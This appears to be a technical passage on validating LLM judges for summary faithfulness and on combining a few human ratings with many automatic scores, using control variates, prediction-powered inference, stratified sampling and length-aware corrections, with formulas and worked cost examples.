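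A second judge can't correct the first if both make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on the items from seven sets of texts where Jev made its most confident errors, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the error, compared with 50% expected if the judges had erred independently. Human raters had also disagreed on most of these items that several people had rated, so some of the "errors" may be disputable labels. Cascades that began with Jev, with thresholds tested on separate data, beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points when the LLM judges ran at their default settings. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost, but on school essays, where Jev's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, the cascade cost 99.8% as much as the LLM judge alone.

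Both studies changed the judge between stages and kept the text the same. A cascade that changes the text instead could do better, because the second stage would include evidence that the first lacked. But it can also fail in a way that theirs can't, when the search misses the passage that contradicts a claim. The judge may then give a wrong verdict with high confidence, and the cascade will stop before reaching the full source.

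The developer can test for this in the pilot because every summary there has both readings and a human label. Verdicts from the shorter reading that are above the proposed threshold should be compared with the human labels, not with the whole-source verdicts, since the two readings may share errors. The developer should count errors separately for confident approvals and confident rejections, because an evaluator that approved nearly everything would still have a low overall error rate. Errors on long sources should also be counted separately, because a guarantee for the whole pilot can hide a high error rate in one length group. The binomial bound assumes independent items, so it will be too optimistic when there are several sentences or summaries per document, and resampling by source is safer.

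After the pilot, having people periodically check a random sample of confident verdicts would show whether the error rate has changed. The uncertain verdicts alone can't show this, because the errors that matter here are in the confident verdicts, which the cascade keeps.

### Changes that call for a new validation

A new judge model needs a new test even when it comes from the same company. In DocScope, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised κ by 0.19 on regions but by only 0.02 on facts. The developer can reuse the pilot's human ratings, so the test uses only tokens, but must set any confidence threshold again. Developers should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, since a provider can change the model behind an undated name. Verdicts can vary even without an update. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71. Repeating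 part of the pilot on the same day measures this variation and gives a baseline for judging later differences.

A new domain needs new human ratings. Jev's confidence failed on the essays, and Zhong and Litman's splitting method helped on papers and reports but hurt on a mixed collection. New summarisers need fresh ratings too, because errors that were common in the pilot may have become rare.

Longer texts also need new ratings, even if the judge and the subject stay the same. Retrieving 300 tokens covers 3% of a 10,000-token source but only 0.3% of a 100,000-token source, where the search has many more passages to choose from. A pilot with sources of up to 10,000 tokens can't show how often the search will miss the evidence at 100,000. The simplest safeguard is to record the lengths of the longest source and candidate in the pilot and have the program flag anything longer, so that a person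 can check a sample of the flagged verdicts before anyone relies on them.

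## Combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores

New systems and longer texts need new human ratings, and a developer can rarely afford many. A small random sample can be enough to estimate a system's average rating, because automatic scores for the unrated candidates make the estimate more precise. The automatic scores don't have to be accurate, because the rated sample shows how far off they are on average and the developer subtracts that error.

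### Correcting the average score

Suppose a system has written 1,500 summaries, and the evaluator's scores for them average 7.8 out of 10. People rate a random 100 and give an average of 6.9, while the evaluator's average for the same 100 is 7.6. The evaluator scores about 0.7 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the average for all 1,500 is 7.8 − 0.7 = 7.1. This is higher than the raters' 6.9 because the rated sample seems to have been slightly worse than the full set.

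Let Y be a human rating, F an evaluator score, N the number of scored candidates and n the number of those that people rate. The estimate is

mean of F over N + mean of (Y − F) over n.

Because the rated sample is random, the two averages of F are equal in expectation and cancel out. What remains is the average human rating, however biased the evaluator is. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − F)/n + [Var(Y) − Var(Y − F)]/N.

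With many automatic scores, the first term dominates, so the corrected estimate is better than one from human ratings alone only if Y − F varies less than Y. An evaluator with erratic scores would make the estimate worse.

A weight λ on the scores solves this problem:

estimate = mean of Y over n + λ × (mean of F over N − mean of F over n).

The rated candidates are among the scored ones, so the difference in brackets has variance Var(F)(1/n − 1/N), and its covariance with the mean rating is −Cov(Y, F)(1/n − 1/N). The variance of the estimate is therefore

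Var(Y)/n + (1/n − 1/N) × [λ²Var(F) − 2λCov(Y, F)].

It is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), the slope of a regression of ratings on scores. With r for the correlation between ratings and scores, this gives

variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

Only more ratings can reduce the first term, which comes from the part of the ratings the evaluator can't predict. If r is 0, the formula becomes Var(Y)/n, the variance for ratings alone. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and r is 0.6, the 95% interval in the example narrows from ±0.39 to ±0.32.

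The r in this formula is the correlation across one system's candidates, not across system averages. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, found that a version of ROUGE correlated well with human judgment across question-answering systems, but its correlation across the individual answers of one system was only 0.31.

### How many scores to buy for each rating

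If a rating costs c(h) and a score costs c(g), a budget of n × c(h) + N × c(g) gives the lowest variance when

N/n = r/√(1 − r²) × √(c(h)/c(g)).

Compared with spending the same money on ratings alone, the variance is then multiplied by

[√(1 − r²) + r × √(c(g)/c(h))]².

A budget of $20 per rated summary would pay three people about $29 an hour to check 20 clauses each, at the speed Krishna and colleagues measured.

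| Cost per score | Correlation with ratings | Scored candidates per rated one | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 0.6 | 15 | 31% |
| $0.15 | 0.7 | 11 | 40% |
| Free | 0.6 | No limit | 36% |

In the first case, $2,075 buys 100 ratings and 1,500 scores. Ratings alone would cost about $3,010 for the same precision.

The judge that costs three times as much is the better buy, and would remain so at up to about $0.55 per score. Even a free judge with a correlation of 0.6 can't match it. Cutting the evaluator's tokens therefore doesn't save money overall if agreement drops noticeably. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices for the 20-sentence summary, including output, judging from retrieved passages costs $0.212 and one call with the whole source costs $0.244. If retrieval gives a correlation of 0.6, using the whole source only has to raise the correlation to 0.607 to justify the extra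 $0.032.

Unless the long reports already exist, the developer also has to pay to generate each one before the evaluator can score it. If each report costs $1 to generate, the saving in the first case falls from 31% to 16%, and the best ratio is about three scored reports per rated one.

The same reasoning extends to several evaluators. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a method for splitting a fixed budget among automatic raters with different costs. A developer could score every report using retrieved passages, score some using the whole source, and have people rate a few.

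### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

Chaganty and colleagues introduced the method to language evaluation as control variates, a standard technique for reducing the variance of simulations. They tested it on news summaries and answers to search questions, using 10,000 human judgments and metrics such as ROUGE. It saved only 7% to 13% of the ratings, which corresponds to an r of about 0.27 to 0.36. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same metric could have a lower worst-case variance.

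Part of the problem was noise in the human ratings. Let γ be the variance of this noise divided by the variance of true quality, and ρ the metric's correlation with noise-free ratings. The method then cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ).

For ratings of overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of human ratings needed. When people instead edited each summary, and the amount they changed served as the rating, γ fell to 0.36. With noise-free ratings, the existing metrics would have saved 30% to 41% of the ratings.

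Under the same formula, if γ is 1, ρ is 0.7 and there are many scored candidates, one rater on each of 300 summaries gives a variance 40% lower than three raters on each of 100. Several raters per summary are useful for measuring agreement on single texts, but averaging over many texts already cancels much of the raters' noise. Having people rate only part of each summary involves a similar trade-off, since each rating takes less work but is noisier.

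In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals that are valid for any predictor. They note that their estimator for an average is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added the weight λ so that a poor predictor does essentially no harm. But the developer has to estimate λ from the rated sample, which can add noise when there are few ratings.

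*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied the approach to comparing AI models, and many evaluation papers have followed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. People must rate a random sample of the candidates that the evaluator scores, not just short reports chosen for convenience. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the scores must also not depend on the ratings used for the correction. If a developer used the pilot ratings to choose the judge's prompt or reading condition, the correction needs new ratings. The method estimates the average rating that the raters would have given, so it doesn't account for errors they tend to overlook.

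### When a judge can at most halve the ratings

With unlimited automatic scores, the method is equivalent to having 1/(1 − r²) times as many human ratings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task.

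Good systems are hard to evaluate this way. Suppose, for example, that a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of faithful summaries and 95% of unfaithful ones.

| Summaries that are faithful | r² | Equivalent increase in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.78 | 4.6 times |
| 95% | 0.45 | 1.8 times |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows. But when only 5% of the summaries are unfaithful, its false alarms are about as common as the real errors it catches, so its verdicts predict much less of the variation in human verdicts. A high agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee any saving in human ratings, because a judge could reach one here by approving most summaries at random.

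The proof covers yes-or-no ratings and verdicts, random sampling and unbiased estimates. Dorner and colleagues show that a similar limit applies to the tuned method when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. So larger savings are possible where checking a text is much easier than writing it, which may be true of some faithfulness checks. For graded ratings, such as the percentage of supported sentences, the developer can only measure r and calculate the saving.

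In the experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one, or when a judge gave probabilities for a somewhat weaker model. The models tested are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates, so it also applies to newer judges evaluating equally new systems.

### Rating uncertain candidates more often

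Collecting expensive ratings for a fixed share of candidates wastes some effort on those that the evaluator already scores accurately. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best fixed share and the best rule for varying the chance of an expensive rating by candidate. Under this rule, the chance is proportional to the expected size of the evaluator's error (the square root of its expected squared error), up to a threshold above which the candidate always gets an expensive rating.

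The estimate must then correct for the unequal chances. If candidate i had a probability π(i) of being rated, its contribution to the average is

F(i) + (Y(i) − F(i))/π(i) if someone rated it, and F(i) if not.

Suppose an evaluator's scores are accurate for 800 candidates where its confidence is high and 2 points too high for 200 where its confidence is low. Its average error is 0.4 points. People rate 5% of the high-confidence group and 20% of the low-confidence group, which is 40 candidates from each. The unweighted average of the 80 errors is 1 point, which is far too large a correction. With weights, each rated high-confidence candidate counts as 20 candidates and each low-confidence one as 5, which gives (40 × 20 × 0 + 40 × 5 × 2)/1,000 = 0.4 points.

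A cascade that sends people only its uncertain verdicts can't provide the ratings needed to correct the automatic scores, because candidates with confident verdicts have no chance of being rated by people, and no weighting can make up for that.

The largest measured savings came from comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. Active sampling reached a typical error of 5 percentage points in the win rate with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone needed. These conditions favoured a correction, because the expensive ratings were majority votes of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not human judgments, and the cheap scores came from a small model trained to predict those votes.

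The study also used human labels of whether evidence supported a question-answering system's answers, a task close to faithfulness checking. Both sampling rules did better than human ratings alone, but varying the share improved little on keeping it fixed because the evaluator's uncertainty estimates didn't identify its errors well enough.

### Grouping candidates by score and length

Developers can get much of the same benefit without any correction formula by using evaluator scores only to choose which candidates people rate. They sort the candidates by score, divide them into groups (strata), and have people rate the same proportion of each group. The estimate is the mean of the groups' average human ratings, weighted by each group's share of all candidates.

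Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, with ratings for a quarter of the candidates. Sampling without score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling from ten groups on the preference data, and more than twice as high for most of the 19 systems. With ten groups, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because grouping and correction largely use the same information.

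More complicated sampling was riskier. In theory, each group should get ratings in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human ratings, a rule known as Neyman allocation. The standard deviations are unknown beforehand, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from the evaluator's confidence. Across the 19 systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the evaluator scored the answers in its top group as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut that group from 25 ratings to 5, although people had found only 77% of those answers supported.

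A published active method that chose individual answers for human rating beat random selection within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems but beat simple score groups for only four. Using a first round of ratings to decide how to allocate the rest helped in some versions, but even in the best version, the usual 95% intervals contained the true average as little as 88% of the time. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines groups with a correction inside each one, which helps most when the groups are coarse.

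For long texts, it makes sense to group by source length and candidate length first, then by score. Every length then appears in the sample in its proper share, and the developer can report each length separately. If a correction is needed, it can differ by length:

estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of candidates) × (corrected average in the group).

The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of the variances of the group estimates, each multiplied by the square of the group's share of candidates. If long reports make up half the candidates and their ratings have twice the standard deviation of those for short ones, giving them 60 of 90 ratings instead of 45 reduces the variance by 10%. This gain is small, and a wrong guess about the standard deviations could erase it. Long reports also take longer to rate, so the best number of ratings for a group is proportional to its share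 times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the time per rating.

Estimates can get worse when groups have too few ratings. In one of the preference collections, 100 ratings were spread across 40 groups, 30 of which got only two each, and halving the number of groups improved the estimates. For a sample of that size, two or three length groups with a few score groups in each are probably enough.

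### Comparing systems whose outputs differ in length

Suppose an evaluator is accurate on short reports but scores long ones a point too high. System A writes short reports and system B writes long ones. People rate the same number of reports from each system, and the developer uses all the ratings to calculate a single correction of 0.5 points.

| System | True average rating | Evaluator's average | With pooled correction | With correction by length |
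|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short reports | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| B, long reports | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The pooled correction subtracts the same number from both systems' averages, so B still leads by 0.6 points. This error is easy to miss because the correction does give the right average for the two systems combined. More ratings would narrow the confidence interval around the difference but wouldn't remove the error.

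When comparing two systems, correcting the automatic scores separately for each length works if the evaluator makes the same average error on both systems' reports of that length. This may not be true if one system's long reports are detailed and the other's are padded. Estimating the correction from each system's own human ratings is safest, but it requires a rated sample from every system.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong with yes-or-no verdicts. A common method estimates the true pass rate as

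(judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of good outputs the judge accepts and specificity the share of bad ones it rejects. If the denominator is 0.3, an error of 3 percentage points in the numerator becomes an error of 10 points in the estimate. On biology questions, one judge had a denominator of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In the biology test, a correction shared between the models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

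Using human ratings to correct automatic scores is also better than applying an assumed length penalty. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that summary length correlated strongly and positively with human scores in SummEval, and that removing the effect of length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries.

Where possible, both systems should summarise the same sources, and people should rate both summaries of each source in the sample. The developer then applies the correction to the differences between the systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on six sets of translations. Using different sources for each system raised the variance of corrected comparisons by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the set. An LLM judge's scores alone gave very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only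 about 30% of the time, while corrected intervals did so close to 95% of the time.

With many scored pairs, the share of human ratings saved is the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences within pairs. If that correlation is 0.4, the saving is 16%. The saving can be much smaller than the ordinary correlation between scores would suggest, because variation in source difficulty can raise the ordinary correlation but cancels out within each pair.

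Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few ratings. They found a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences, more reliable.

A sampling plan can improve estimates of systems' average ratings without improving the choice between systems. In the study by Liu and colleagues, allocating ratings by the evaluator's confidence improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. But at 250 ratings per system, it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for equal proportions. A developer who wants to choose the best system should therefore test how often a sampling plan identifies it, using a set of candidates that people have already rated in full.
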